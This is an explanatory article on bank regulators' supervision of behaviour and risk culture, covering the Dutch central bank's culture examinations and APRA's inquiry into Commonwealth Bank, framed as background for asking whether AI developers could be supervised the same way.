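# How financial regulators supervise behaviour and risk culture, and whether AI developers could be supervised the same way

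## What is culture supervision and why did bank regulators begin it?

In culture supervision, a regulator directly examines how people in a firm behave, make decisions and speak up, in addition to checking the firm's rules and figures. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), pioneered it. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, DNB's 2015 handbook for fellow supervisors, dates the start of the programme to 2010, while DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* dates it to 2011. By 2015, DNB was reporting interest from sectors outside finance. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, took up the subject across the industry it regulates after a 2018 inquiry into Commonwealth Bank. Bank regulators have a lot in place before they start supervising culture, and whether the method could work on the companies that train the most capable AI models depends partly on what a regulator needs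 before it can start.

### What a bank supervisor does

A prudential supervisor is a public authority that checks whether the people in charge of banks and insurers run them soundly enough to stay solvent. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from many countries, sets the minimum global standards for this work in 29 principles. Its *Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) puts safety and soundness above any other task a supervisor has. The supervisor must have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records. It can raise the requirements for a single bank. It can also order corrective action, impose sanctions or revoke the licence, and it can do so before the bank breaks the law if it judges that the bank is likely to engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". The Basel Committee's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) states that supervision cannot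 and should not assure anyone that banks will not fail.

Much of the traditional work concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) uses a bank with $100 of assets, $90 of debts and $10 of capital. Bad loans shrink the assets while the debts stay where they are, so the owners' share takes the whole loss:

| | Assets | Owed to depositors and lenders | Capital |
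|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| After $4 of losses | $96 | $90 | $6 |
| After $12 of losses | $88 | $90 | –$2 |

In the last row, the bank is insolvent. People often speak of banks "holding" capital. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, calls this misleading because capital is a source of funds, not cash kept in reserve. Capital is meant to cover unexpected losses, while a bank can cover expected losses through the interest it charges. For example, a bank that lends £1 each to 100 people and expects five to default can break even by charging slightly more than 5% interest. Riskier loans can produce more unexpected losses, so regulators calculate the capital requirement on risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets scaled by riskiness. A supervisor can also require a particular bank to have extra capital, called a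 capital add-on, until it fixes named weaknesses.

Responsibility for risk inside a bank starts with the board. A typical Dutch company has two boards, a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that oversees the managers. Below the boards, banks divide risk duties among three lines. Business units take risks and are accountable for them, independent risk and compliance staff check the business units, and internal audit checks both. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* endorses this model.

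All of this can be in place and still not work. A supervisory board may have the right number of members, the right expertise and timely information, yet never contradict the chief executive. DNB's handbook distinguishes "design, structures and processes" from "social processes", such as whether the overseers stand firm when the managers push back.

Banks can also lose a lot of money through non-financial risk, which comes from operations, compliance failures or misconduct rather than from bad loans. DNB's example is the rigging of Libor, an interest rate that banks helped to set and that served as a reference for mortgages and other products worldwide. The handbook lists fines of €260 million for Royal Bank of Scotland, €259 million for Deutsche Bank and €774 million for Rabobank.

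### What "culture" means here

DNB took its concept of culture mainly from the management scholar Edgar Schein. Schein defined an organisation's culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems. These assumptions worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Culture in this sense can be dangerous because it is based on what succeeded in the past. A bank that made good money for ten years by approving loans fast will teach its recruits that fast approval is good banking.

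Schein described three layers of culture. The surface layer consists of artefacts, which a visitor can see or hear, such as the company logo or the way people dress. The next layer consists of values, the principles and goals that people in the firm consider worthwhile, such as customer focus or wanting to be the best. The deepest layer consists of basic assumptions about how the world works and whom to trust, which people take for granted and often don't know they have.

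DNB kept the three-layer structure but changed the contents. It draws its version as an iceberg, with behaviour at the visible tip, particularly in decision-making, leadership and communication. Group dynamics are below the waterline, and mindset is at the bottom. For example, a trading floor where people want excitement and quick results has a different mindset from an internal audit department. The change suits examiners because how a board argues about an acquisition affects the bank's soundness more than the bank's logo does.

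Culture remains hard to define. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 25 DNB staff, executives and outside advisers about the Dutch programme, and the bankers kept asking what DNB considered a good culture. Anthropologists have disputed the meaning of culture for more than a century, including whether it exists independently or is just a description that observers impose on many separate acts. They also generally decline to judge one culture by an outside standard. Organisational psychologists are more willing to make such judgements and to say what causes what. A supervisor can hardly avoid doing both. For example, if a chief executive bullies the management board because of personal character, a replacement solves the problem, but if the bullying comes from how the whole bank works, the next chief executive may well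 behave the same way.

The narrower term "risk culture" means the shared habits and assumptions that determine how a firm's people notice, discuss and handle risk. Mirea Raaijmakers, the organisational psychologist who formerly led DNB's programme, sees no big distinction between risk culture and organisational culture. In an interview for Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a survey of supervisors' views, Raaijmakers described risk culture as organisational culture seen close up, in day-to-day risk management, and said people find the term confusing. Starling Insights found that the participants had no agreed definition of culture. Some would limit supervision to risk culture, while others would go much wider.

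### Why 2008 changed some supervisors' minds

DNB says that before the crisis its supervision mostly looked backward and concentrated on financial risks, systems and controls. International standards had a similar focus. *Supervisory Standards and the Slow Rise of Culture* (Dahlgren and Lawrence, 2025) recounts that the bodies that write them had worked on structure and independence since the 1990s and treated culture as a secondary concern.

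The main response to the crisis was technical. Conley and colleagues list higher capital requirements, stress tests and "living wills", which are plans for winding up a large bank without bringing down others. Governance reforms came next, including board-level risk committees and limits on executive pay. DNB thought the tighter regulation was necessary but doubted it would be enough. Capital and liquidity rules had been in force before 2008 and had not prevented excessive risk-taking. In DNB's view, governance structures had also been mostly adequate, and the weakness was in how boards and managers behaved within them. DNB also worried that public trust in banks had fallen, because it considered that trust necessary for financial stability.

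Supervising culture was also meant to catch problems earlier. In a 2015 VoxEU column, writers from DNB traced "tomorrow's solvency and liquidity problems" to undesirable behaviour today. A poor lending decision shows up on the balance sheet only after the loans have gone bad. An examiner who notices that nobody dares to question the chief executive might catch the problem years earlier, and might deal with one root cause instead of a series of incidents.

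The rules' failure may not mean that culture was the missing cause, since rules can also fail because they are too weak. Conley and colleagues list several causes of the crisis, including excessive leverage (too much debt on too little capital), lightly regulated shadow banking and pay schemes that rewarded borrowing. Someone could accept that list and conclude that the banks simply needed more capital.

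When Rabobank blamed "rotten apples" for the Libor manipulation, DNB replied that leadership, strategy, performance management and incentives might have made it possible. That was reasonable to check, because staff at several banks had done the same thing. The scandal broke five years after 2008, which DNB also took as a sign that the underlying culture had survived the crisis. That does not follow, because misconduct often comes to light years after it happened.

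DNB cites research that is broad but rather indirect. It cites a review of 55 papers published since 2000 on culture and company performance, most of which found a link, though performance also shapes culture. It also cites a survey of 500,000 employees in more than 85 countries, in which people at firms with high-integrity cultures were 67% less likely to observe misconduct. That difference is large, but it is a correlation across companies of all kinds, and it concerns misconduct rather than banks running out of capital.

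The evidence linking misconduct to collapse comes more from individual cases. Charles Randell formerly chaired the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator of how financial firms treat customers and markets. In *Where Culture Meets Prudential Supervision* (Randell, 2025), he writes that conduct problems are often "lead indicators of fatal prudential failings". He cites Credit Suisse, which had tax-evasion and employee-surveillance scandals before it collapsed. Because such cases are chosen after a bank fails, they don't show how many banks had similar scandals and survived.

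This evidence is a decent reason to look at behaviour but a weak basis for predicting which bank will fail. Standard-setters have still moved some way towards DNB's approach. In the 2024 introduction to its principles, the Basel Committee counts assessing the robustness of a bank's risk culture as a key component of effective supervision. Senior supervisors are still divided. Ben Gully, who co-chairs a Basel Committee group on supervisory cooperation, told Starling Insights that he was "curious but skeptical" about how far supervisors can go. Even Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, was wary of focusing too much on culture when he spoke to Starling Insights, and preferred to talk about behaviour and the governance that affects it.

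### What it adds to rules, penalties and vetting

Regulators had other ways to influence conduct long before DNB hired psychologists, and some of them involve the word "culture".

The most familiar way to supervise banks is to write rules that tell every bank what it must or must not do. The Dutch central bank (DNB) refuses to write such rules for culture because, in its view, each institution has its own habits and its board must answer for them. DNB does treat groupthink, where the wish for consensus pushes out information and doubts, as a risk for any board in any circumstances. Beyond that, it assesses whether a board's way of working endangers that particular bank.

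American authorities have for years considered a company's culture when they settle cases, and may defer prosecution or reduce a penalty if its compliance systems appear robust. Conley and colleagues point out that authorities use these inquiries to decide how much blame a company deserves for something that has already happened. DNB's examiners, by contrast, can assess a bank's culture before anything has gone wrong.

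A fit and proper test vets individuals. The regulator checks whether a candidate for a senior post has the expertise, integrity and time for the job, and looks for conflicts of interest, a criminal record or adverse regulatory judgments. But ten people can each pass and still make a bad board if nine of them defer to the tenth. DNB's culture examiners therefore study the group and the roles people play in it, and leave individual competence to the fit and proper test. The two are not fully separate in practice, as DNB acknowledges that its culture work led to the dismissal of board members in a number of cases.

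### A grid of approaches

Supervisors address behaviour in quite different ways. Raaijmakers's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* classifies their activities by whether they work on site or from a distance, and whether they focus on formal or informal drivers of behaviour. Formal drivers are those a firm sets out on paper, such as reporting lines and incentive schemes. Informal drivers are unwritten rules, relationships among colleagues, and what people believe and value.

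| | Formal drivers | Informal drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **On site** | *Selective*: inspections of governance, roles or pay | *Intensive*: interviews, observation and focus groups, as in the Dutch reviews |
| **From a distance** | *Detecting*: risk behaviours as one input to a firm's risk profile | *Mixed*: industry-wide surveys, and self-assessments like those APRA has required |

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, illustrates the difference between the columns. It had gone eight months without a chief risk officer, which anyone could have seen from an organisation chart. Explaining why its leaders were comfortable with the vacancy requires looking at informal drivers. Raaijmakers blames overconfidence, and thinks it is almost impossible to identify such drivers from documents alone.

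Most supervision nevertheless focuses on the formal drivers in the left-hand column, and much of it happens at a distance. Formal drivers are easier to examine and require less specialised staff. For legal reasons, Raaijmakers also considers it undesirable for a regulator to take measures based solely on qualitative evidence about informal drivers. Rules that make named executives answerable for parts of a firm therefore sit on the formal side, on the border between *Selective* and *Detecting*.

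Raaijmakers, who built the Dutch programme, wants supervisors to move towards the *Intensive* corner but acknowledges that the deep reviews were hard to scale. DNB completed only a little over fifty in its first five years. A regulator can request self-assessments from many firms at once, but if Schein is right that people seldom notice their deepest assumptions, even a sincere self-assessment may miss what the regulator most needs to know.

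The grid classifies how supervisors examine culture but doesn't cover how they respond to a bad finding. DNB relies mostly on persuading the board and becomes directive in serious cases, while APRA has backed its findings with additional capital requirements. One contributor to Starling Insights argues that, in the short to medium term, supervisors should diagnose the problem well and then prioritise capital to make the bank more resilient, because changing a culture through the board takes a long time and might not work.

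## Who carries out the Dutch culture examinations?

### The first recruits

To prepare for supervising culture, DNB gave two members of its integrity unit, which dealt with problems such as money laundering and fraud, seven months to read research on organisational psychology (how people behave at work), leadership, decision-making and corporate culture. From 2010, it also recruited eight specialists for a new expert centre. Conley and colleagues list four organisational psychologists, two specialists in change management and two lawyers with banking experience. Wijnand Nuijts, the lawyer who had led the integrity unit, headed the new team.

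Some people inside DNB were sceptical of the programme. According to the foreword to DNB's 2015 handbook, they asked whether the central bank was doing consultants' work. It was a fair question, since four of the nine team members profiled in the handbook had been consultants. But consultants work for the firm's management, which can ignore their report, whereas DNB can keep coming back and, in serious cases, tell the board what to do.

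Of the nine people profiled in the handbook, four had trained as organisational psychologists, four had studied law and one business administration. Three had worked for banks or other financial firms, including one who had been a regional managing director at a Dutch commercial bank. None of the profiles mentions experience in credit risk or trading. A later head of the centre, Aloys Wijngaards, studied theology and economics and wrote a doctoral thesis on the meaning of life and ethics in economic behaviour, according to the Florence School of Banking and Finance's profile *Aloys Wijngaards*.

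### What a psychologist adds

If a bank wants to buy a competitor, a financial examiner can check the price, the forecasts and how much capital the bank would have left. A psychologist looks at how the board reached its decision, including who raised doubts, how the chief executive reacted, and what the quiet members say when interviewed alone. According to DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, the questions its examiners ask about a board include whether everyone can make themselves heard and whether everyone realises how their own behaviour affects the group.

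Raaijmakers thinks this takes specialist training because people learn what is normal mostly by watching what their close colleagues do. In an interview with Starling Insights, she said that incentive schemes and messages from the top also influence conduct, but far less.

The training matters most when two banks have the same symptoms. In its 2023 review of bank culture, DNB describes two banks where senior managers worked together badly. At both, decisions were slow, managers had not acted properly on integrity failings, and risk and compliance staff had too little say. Both boards had split into camps. At one bank, the camps disagreed about the bank's purpose, and so about how much weight to give the commercial side against the control functions. At the other, they disagreed about whether the bank needed loyal leaders with a long track record or newcomers with a fresh outlook. An order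 to involve the risk department earlier would have seemed to fit both banks, but it would not have settled either disagreement.

### Working with the financial examiners

The culture team depends on DNB's regular supervisors, who deal with a bank year-round and often notice the first signs of trouble. The team consults them when it studies the bank's strategy and governance and decides what to focus on. It then shares its findings with them. DNB considers this a useful side effect of the programme, because the regular supervisors learn the root causes of problems they had been treating one at a time.

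DNB keeps the culture examiners in a separate unit so that they can contradict the regular supervisors, who may see a bank's habits as normal after dealing with it for years. The drawback is that a bank can receive conflicting messages. Regular supervisors often need a shortcoming fixed by a deadline, while the culture examiners may be telling the same board to stop relying on quick fixes and think about causes. In the 2023 review, DNB acknowledges that its short-term and long-term aims can look contradictory to a bank. It adds that supervisors may reinforce the habit of quick fixes through their detailed questions and the measures they require.

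### Keeping judgements consistent

Two psychologists could watch the same board and disagree about whether the chief executive is decisive or domineering, so DNB puts at least two culture examiners on every inspection. The team then presents its preliminary conclusions to colleagues who took no part in the inspection and to supervisors from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), the country's conduct regulator. They challenge the conclusions at this stage and again once the team has finalised its assessment.

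Peer challenge can expose a conclusion that rests on one angry interviewee. It is worse at detecting a bias that all examiners share, and the challengers have only the evidence the team collected. Sending two teams to the same board separately and comparing their findings would be a tougher test, but it would double the cost.

DNB could have used scores to make its examinations more consistent. Staff told Conley and colleagues that an early pilot had used a metric, but that DNB abandoned it because it considered culture a matter of judgement and feared a box-ticking exercise. Some bankers wanted measurable indicators and comparisons between banks, while others valued the flexibility. DNB accepts in its 2023 review that it can compare institutions only to a limited extent because it tailors each examination to the institution. A bank that receives a harsh report therefore can't easily check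 whether the examiners would have judged a competitor the same way.

### How many examinations a team can make

FINSIA, a professional body for finance workers in Australia and New Zealand, reported on a visit by Nuijts to Australia. By then he had a team of 13 experts, which had completed about 100 assessments in eight years. Together with earlier counts, this gives a rough idea of the pace:

| Point in time | Assessments so far | Average per year |
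|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 52 to 54 | 10 to 11 |
| Early 2017 | about 70 | 10 to 11 |
| After eight years | about 100 | 12 to 13 |

The first row shows a range because DNB's handbook gives 52 assessments in the text and 54 in a table. The 54 are 20 assessments of banks, 17 of insurers, 11 of pension funds and 6 of trust offices (firms that manage companies for others). DNB did the last 30 or so assessments in roughly two years, about 15 a year. The team may have become larger or faster, or the later total may include lighter reviews.

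A team of 13 can therefore probably carry out 12 to 15 examinations a year, so each one takes between ten and thirteen months of one expert's time. According to FINSIA, the desk research, surveys and interviews take around two months, which is only four months of work for two examiners. The examiners must also observe a board meeting, defend their conclusions to colleagues, write the report, argue it through with the board and check later whether anything changed. Outside the examinations, they develop the method and do research, and several members of the 2015 team were writing doctoral theses.

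Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, told Starling Insights that the European system of bank supervision covers more than a hundred banks. At this pace, a team of 13 would need about seven to eight years to examine each of them once. It therefore has to choose which banks to examine, and DNB chooses by risk, favouring large institutions and those where supervisors already have concerns.

The team would complete even fewer examinations if each one went deeper. Several bankers told Conley and colleagues that DNB concentrated too much on the top of the organisation, and one suggested giving the examiners three months in the bank with no instructions. With two examiners per case, that would add six person-months of work to each examination and cut the team's output from around 15 a year to around ten.

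Raaijmakers told Starling Insights that DNB had found a way to cover more firms through annual risk profiling, though she would have liked to do more. She also wants supervisors to use machine learning on audit systems, internal policies and the digital traces of employees' daily work. Such tools might help a small team decide which banks to visit, but they would not reduce the time it then spends arguing with the board.

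### Are the examiners too junior?

The most consistent complaint about staffing in the interviews by Conley and colleagues was that examiners were too junior to have credibility with senior bankers. One member of the banking community described retired executives on bank boards who found it awkward to have a 32-year-old in the room checking whether they were doing their job well. Interviewees who made this complaint usually attributed it to unnamed colleagues.

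Going by the birth years in DNB's handbook, the nine people it profiles turned between 30 and 57 in 2015, with a median age of 41. This doesn't fit a team of recent graduates, but the handbook includes only staff who contributed to it, and they may have been more senior than the rest. DNB also says that most of the team had more than 15 years' experience in supervising behaviour and culture. That can't be literally true, because this work began in 2010, so the figure presumably includes their earlier careers.

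A 41-year-old examiner may still seem young to a retired bank chief. An examiner's age has little bearing on whether a finding is correct, but it can affect whether the board listens, which matters because DNB relies mainly on persuasion. One adviser to the industry thought the bankers' age mattered too, because younger bankers understood much better what DNB was trying to achieve. A regulator could deal with the awkwardness by sending an experienced supervisor along to the difficult meetings, without changing who does the analysis.

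### Do they know enough?

The bankers whom Conley and colleagues quote were more worried about whether DNB understood culture than about whether its psychologists understood banking. One warned that giving unskilled people this "toolbox" would create a monster. Another view was that the programme risked becoming a hobby for psychologists. Others valued the psychologists' feedback, and one wanted DNB to replace some of its "hard-core financial people" to build a more mixed team.

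When bankers doubt the examiners' competence, the evidence the examiners collect can be misleading. One bank chief executive said that his board settled its disagreements before the meeting DNB would observe, because the examiners might misinterpret open disagreement. The examiners therefore saw a more harmonious board than the real one. Conley and colleagues found the board's caution odd, since DNB's staff and many bankers had told them that open debate was a sign of health.

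DNB's best reply is an evaluation by an independent Dutch consultancy, which spoke to board members of nine institutions and to outside experts. It found the supervision professional and respectful and praised DNB's expertise. Conley and colleagues also describe the examiners they met as serious and well educated in their fields. Both judgements concern the examiners' professionalism, which doesn't guarantee that they assess boards correctly. The staff's own replies are harder to assess because DNB's management did not allow the researchers to quote them.

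The complaints have limits as evidence too. The study was small, several bankers declined to take part, and people under examination have reasons to dislike their examiners. The interviews show that some bankers have these complaints, but not how many.

Limited banking knowledge is still a risk, even if few people complained about it. A board might approve a proposal with little discussion because its members are afraid of the chief executive or because the proposal is routine, and someone from outside banking could mistake one for the other. The regular supervisors can supply some of that knowledge, and recruitment can supply more. Maijoor told Starling Insights that he insists on having people from the private sector across DNB's supervisory staff, which takes extra effort.

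### Other regulators, and the banks themselves

DNB's method spread first through its closest partners. In 2014, DNB and the AFM studied how well financial firms handled major changes, and by 2015 one of DNB's culture examiners was also an interim manager at the AFM. According to DNB, European supervisors have used the method on banks outside the Netherlands since 2014, and nine of the 19 banks in its 2023 review were foreign.

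Raaijmakers says Australia, a couple of other European countries and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York are among those that adopted some of DNB's work, though this need not mean they hired teams of psychologists. She told Starling Insights that all of them had first experienced "some kind of pain". Canada was slower, which she puts down to an easygoing financial industry. Her explanation is plausible, but she helped to create the method. She would like an international body such as the Basel Committee to develop a standard approach that many countries could use.

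Banks wanted the same skills. By 2018, Raaijmakers was global head of behavioural risk at ING, one of the largest banks that DNB supervises. Wieke Scholten, another psychologist on the 2015 team, later spent two years as head of behavioural risk at the British bank NatWest. In its 2023 review, DNB reported that some banks had set up departments to monitor and influence their own culture.

These moves can help supervision, because a bank with its own specialists can examine far more teams than DNB could. But they also take experienced people away from a small unit, and an examiner who hopes to work for a bank may hesitate to criticise it. DNB kept some of its early staff. Ingeborg Rademakers and Melanie de Waal, who both appear in the 2015 handbook, wrote the 2023 review.

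### The Dutch unit in 2025 and 2026

In June 2024, DNB's organisation chart included an Expert Centre on Governance, Behaviour & Culture (DNB, 2024). By January 2025, it listed an Expert Centre on Business Models, Governance & Behaviour instead (DNB, 2025). The new name, which omits "culture", was still in use in July 2026 (DNB, 2026). A separate team on the banking side covers business models and governance, and the Dutch version of the chart adds behaviour to that team's name (DNB, 2026). The charts don't include staff numbers, so they don't show whether DNB has more or fewer culture specialists than the 13 Nuijts had.

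The new name could mean that the work has become routine, or that it has lost importance. DNB's *Visie op Toezicht 2025*, its supervisory strategy for 2025 to 2028, supports the first reading. In it, DNB makes governance and behaviour a fixed part of regular supervision and promises to give them as much attention as before. Maijoor's comments support the second. He told Starling Insights that he was reluctant to assess the personal styles and interactions of top management teams, because such assessments are hard to link to a prudential supervisor's powers and objectives. DNB had originally hired psychologists to study those interactions.

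Money and staff are also limited. The strategy describes supervisory capacity as scarce and reserves extra attention for geopolitics, new technology and cyberattacks. An examination takes about a year of one expert's time and has to compete with these priorities for resources.

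## What did Australia's regulator do after the Commonwealth Bank inquiry?

APRA had worked on risk culture for a few years before it investigated Commonwealth Bank. It set up a specialist team for pay, culture and governance in 2015, according to Guerdon Associates' *New APRA team with exclusive focus on remuneration, culture and governance* (2015). In 2016, APRA warned that it "cannot regulate sound risk culture into existence", but promised closer supervision of firms that could not or would not change imprudent behaviour. APRA (2018) later acknowledged that it had still concentrated mostly on financial soundness.

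### The scandals and the panel

Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest financial institution. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, list six incidents that damaged its reputation:

- It mis-sold loans to customers who invested in products recommended by the advisory firm Storm Financial (2008).
- Its financial advisers committed misconduct (2010 and 2011).
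- It charged fees for financial advice it did not provide (2012 to 2015).
- Its insurance arm used an outdated definition of a heart attack (2016).
- It broke money-laundering rules, and AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces them, took legal action (2017).
- It mis-sold credit card insurance (2013 to 2018), including to about 64,000 people who were unemployed and so unlikely to be able to claim.

AUSTRAC's action became public in August 2017, and APRA announced an inquiry on 28 August. It appointed a panel of three: John Laker, who had chaired APRA for 11 years until 2014; Jillian Broadbent, a company director and former investment banker; and Graeme Samuel, who had chaired the national competition regulator.

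Laker knew the industry well, but some of the scandals dated from his own time at APRA. The panel concentrated on the previous five years, which included little of his time there. It also left out financial advice, which APRA does not supervise, so it did not examine two of the six incidents. APRA's terms of reference covered only the bank's failings, so the panel did not examine whether APRA should have acted sooner.

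### How the panel gathered evidence

The panel had just over six months. Its team included 13 current and former APRA staff and 15 people from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, together more than twice as many people as DNB had in its culture unit.

The panel members themselves interviewed 15 current and former directors, chief executives and other top executives. The team interviewed more than 75 senior employees and ran 11 focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen managers. It also received about 6,000 responses to a staff survey and reviewed more than 10,000 documents, including board minutes, audit reports and emails.

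The panel could use its different sources to check what people said against what the bank had done. In the survey, for example, more than 90% of staff agreed that the bank had clearly communicated their responsibilities for managing risk. But the documents described important systems that had no owner. The bank introduced its system for recording collateral in 2006 and still had not identified a business owner for it by the end of 2014.

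### How success dulled the bank's attention

The panel's main conclusion was that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Commonwealth Bank ranked first on many financial measures, and Australia's economy had grown for 27 straight years. People at the bank came to believe, largely because of how it handled financial risks, that it was well run and conservative about risk. This belief also made them less worried about compliance and misconduct. Failures in those areas had not yet caused a large loss, so nothing in the accounts contradicted the belief.

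High customer satisfaction scores had a similar effect. The bank led Australia's four major banks in satisfaction surveys, and one senior leader said these scores were the only thing that drew spontaneous applause at internal meetings. The board received the average scores but no analysis of complaints. A good average can hide very bad treatment of a small group of customers. Customers made 885,849 complaints in one 12-month period. The bank checked only 3.4% of them, or about 30,000, for signs of wider problems, and found about 250 potential issues.

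Laker and colleagues describe four cultural traits behind the failures. Staff were complacent, reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, and did not learn from mistakes. The fourth trait was collegiality, which most companies would want. The bank had been combative under earlier leadership, but the chief executive who took over in 2011 encouraged trust and collaboration, and executives became reluctant to criticise each other's business units. Nearly 80% of the senior leaders interviewed about culture mentioned good intentions. The bank was also reluctant to cut anyone's pay for a bad outcome without evidence of wrongdoing.

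The panel contrasted this "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that oil, nuclear and aviation companies try to maintain, in which staff keep looking for the next failure even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Three failed audits on money laundering

The panel's account is most convincing on anti-money-laundering controls, because the bank's own papers show what happened over four years. In 2013, internal auditors gave these controls a "Red" report, their most serious grade. When they checked on progress in December 2014, they found that the bank had closed four of the five issues without fully addressing the risks. According to a second Red report in 2015, work on one of the 2013 issues had stalled because nobody was responsible for the bank's anti-money-laundering processes.

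Accountability was unclear because these processes ran across several business units. Under the bank's three-lines model, each unit was responsible for the risks it created. But one top executive told the panel that the operational risk team, in the second line, was responsible because it ran the project to fix the controls. Several heads of business units were worried about their own controls between 2014 and 2016, and some told the central risk function. The executive committee should have settled who was responsible, but it had no power to make decisions, and its members described it as an "advisory panel" to the chief executive. It approved funding for anti-money-laundering projects but did not respond as a group until March 2016.

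Escalation to the board was also weak. The board's audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015, but its members usually saw only summaries of such reports and did not ask for the full versions. The executives responsible for the problems did not routinely have to appear before the committee. The audit committee did not formally refer the matter to the board's risk committee, and members who sat only on the risk committee could not remember receiving any Red report on money laundering. The board did ask the risk committee for an update later that year, but the committee's papers did not reflect the problem's seriousness until November 2016. By then, the auditors had warned in a third Red report that significant issues from 2013 and 2015 were still unresolved.

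The complacency is clearest in how the bank handled pay. In November 2016, a management committee considered who should be held accountable for the bank's failure to report certain transactions to AUSTRAC. It struggled to decide because the documents were incomplete and the executives responsible for the deposit machines involved had left. In early August 2017, the board's remuneration committee planned moderate cuts to executives' bonuses, leaving the chief executive a bonus of about 85% of fixed pay. Then AUSTRAC's legal action became public, and the board cut the bonuses to zero. The remuneration committee already had enough information to justify a larger cut, so the publicity seems to have prompted the change.

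The weaknesses made each other worse. Someone with clear responsibility might have fixed the controls despite a passive audit committee, and a more demanding committee might have forced the bank to put someone in charge. The bank had neither, and its leaders saw little reason to worry while profits were good.

The auditors had reported the weaknesses three times, so detection was not the main problem. A supervisor could also have found the lack of an owner and the gap between the committees by reading documents, without psychologists. The interviews were more useful for explaining why capable executives tolerated the situation for so long.

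APRA had also seen part of this. In December 2015, it told the bank that its system for managing operational risk was not effectively identifying, escalating and addressing significant risks. The bank accepted some specific criticisms but rejected the broader conclusion. APRA did not announce the inquiry until 20 months later.

### The 35 recommendations

The panel grouped the changes it wanted under five "levers":

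| Lever | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Stronger oversight of non-financial risks | The audit committee deals directly with the people responsible for serious issues, and top executives form a non-financial risk committee |
| Stricter accountability, backed by pay | The board gives managers clear guidance on adjusting bonuses, and the bank can reclaim pay after serious misconduct |
| More authority and skill for risk and compliance staff | The head of compliance joins a top executive committee and has direct access to the board |
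| Asking "should we?" as well as "can we?" | Leaders consider whether a decision is fair to customers as well as whether it is legal |
| Cultural change | Leaders reflect on their own behaviour and learn to give and accept criticism |

Laker and colleagues write that culture was central to the bank's failings, but only four of the 35 recommendations come from their chapter on culture. Another 21 concern governance, five concern accountability and pay, and five concern how the bank should carry out its repair programme. Most of the recommendations therefore change what Raaijmakers calls formal drivers, such as committees and incentives. A regulator can check these more easily than it can check whether executives have become more self-critical.

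The panel also worried that the bank might not be able to carry out its repair programme, which had about 35 initiatives, some of them barely defined. The bank had already been trying to make the three-lines model work since 2010. APRA made the bank hold extra capital and accepted an enforceable undertaking from it to keep the work on track.

### Asking 36 firms to examine themselves

APRA (2018) published the panel's report in May 2018 and encouraged every firm it regulated to check itself for similar problems. In June, it asked the boards of nine banks and other deposit-takers, 16 insurers and 11 pension trustees to each endorse and submit a written self-assessment. All 36 had replied by mid-December.

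APRA let the boards choose their own method because it thought the choice would show how seriously they took the task. APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) describes a wide range of approaches. Some firms copied the inquiry's methods, using case studies, interviews and staff surveys, and many hired consultants to challenge their conclusions. A few treated the task as a formality and argued that Commonwealth Bank's problems could not arise at firms with a different size or business model.

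APRA judged the answers by three criteria. *Depth* meant looking far enough into the firm for the board to know whether good practices existed at every level. *Challenge* meant having someone test the conclusions so that they did not reflect only the risk department's view. *Insight* meant telling the board what needed to improve and how. Most firms met APRA's expectations for depth and challenge, but only a few produced new insights.

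The result on insight is a little ambiguous. Most boards said they already knew about the weaknesses they listed. A board that knows its firm well should not expect many surprises, but it then has to explain why it has not fixed those weaknesses. Firms usually blamed competing priorities and a lack of money or staff. APRA found that they often acted only after a regulator took an interest or something went wrong.

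In May 2019, APRA reported four themes from the self-assessments:

- **Non-financial risk:** Firms managed it less well than financial risk. Business units often failed to take ownership of risks, so risk staff did part of the work they were supposed to check.
- **Accountability:** It became less clear below the top executives and where a process crossed departments. At one firm, an issue changed owners several times over the years, and all the leaders first responsible for it had left before anyone resolved it.
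- **Old problems:** Many weaknesses were long-standing, and firms often planned to fix symptoms without understanding the causes.
- **Risk culture:** Many firms relied on a few questions in a general staff survey. Few could describe their own culture, except by denying that they shared Commonwealth Bank's traits.

APRA concluded that other firms shared Commonwealth Bank's weaknesses, although most described milder versions. Many of the 36 firms had also neglected non-financial risk, though they were in different industries and can't all have been as successful as Commonwealth Bank. This complicates the panel's explanation, because firms can evidently develop similar problems without such success, even if it may have made Commonwealth Bank's worse. The long economic boom might explain some of the overlap, since all of these firms operated in Australia.

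### Why the boards still rated themselves well

Many self-assessments listed weaknesses in almost every area the inquiry had covered, but still described a respected board, strong executives and a good "tone from the top". APRA's deputy chair, John Lonsdale, found these positive ratings "interesting", and APRA said boards might have a blind spot about their own effectiveness.

Some of these boards may have been good and inherited bad systems. But the board is ultimately responsible for risk management, so a long list of known, unresolved problems counts against it. APRA did not test why boards judged themselves so generously, but there are several likely reasons. The boards were endorsing assessments of their own work, knew APRA would read them, and had just seen APRA penalise Commonwealth Bank. It was also easier to blame complexity or old computer systems than to tell a regulator that the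 chair was too deferential.

Some directors probably also believed what they wrote. Before the inquiry, Commonwealth Bank's board had repeatedly rated its audit committee as well-functioning, and people at the bank called it "slick" and "world class", although its members did not routinely see full Red reports. They had not rigorously compared their work with other banks' practices, so they had little reason to think it was unusual. Outside consultants can supply such comparisons but may be reluctant to criticise the board that hired them.

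### The royal commission and APRA's new programme

While the firms were assessing themselves, Kenneth Hayne was leading a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into misconduct across the financial industry. In his final report, published in February 2019, he held the firms primarily responsible but gave APRA and the conduct regulator, ASIC, secondary responsibility for failing to enforce the law effectively, as LSJ's *Not just a few bad apples* recounts.

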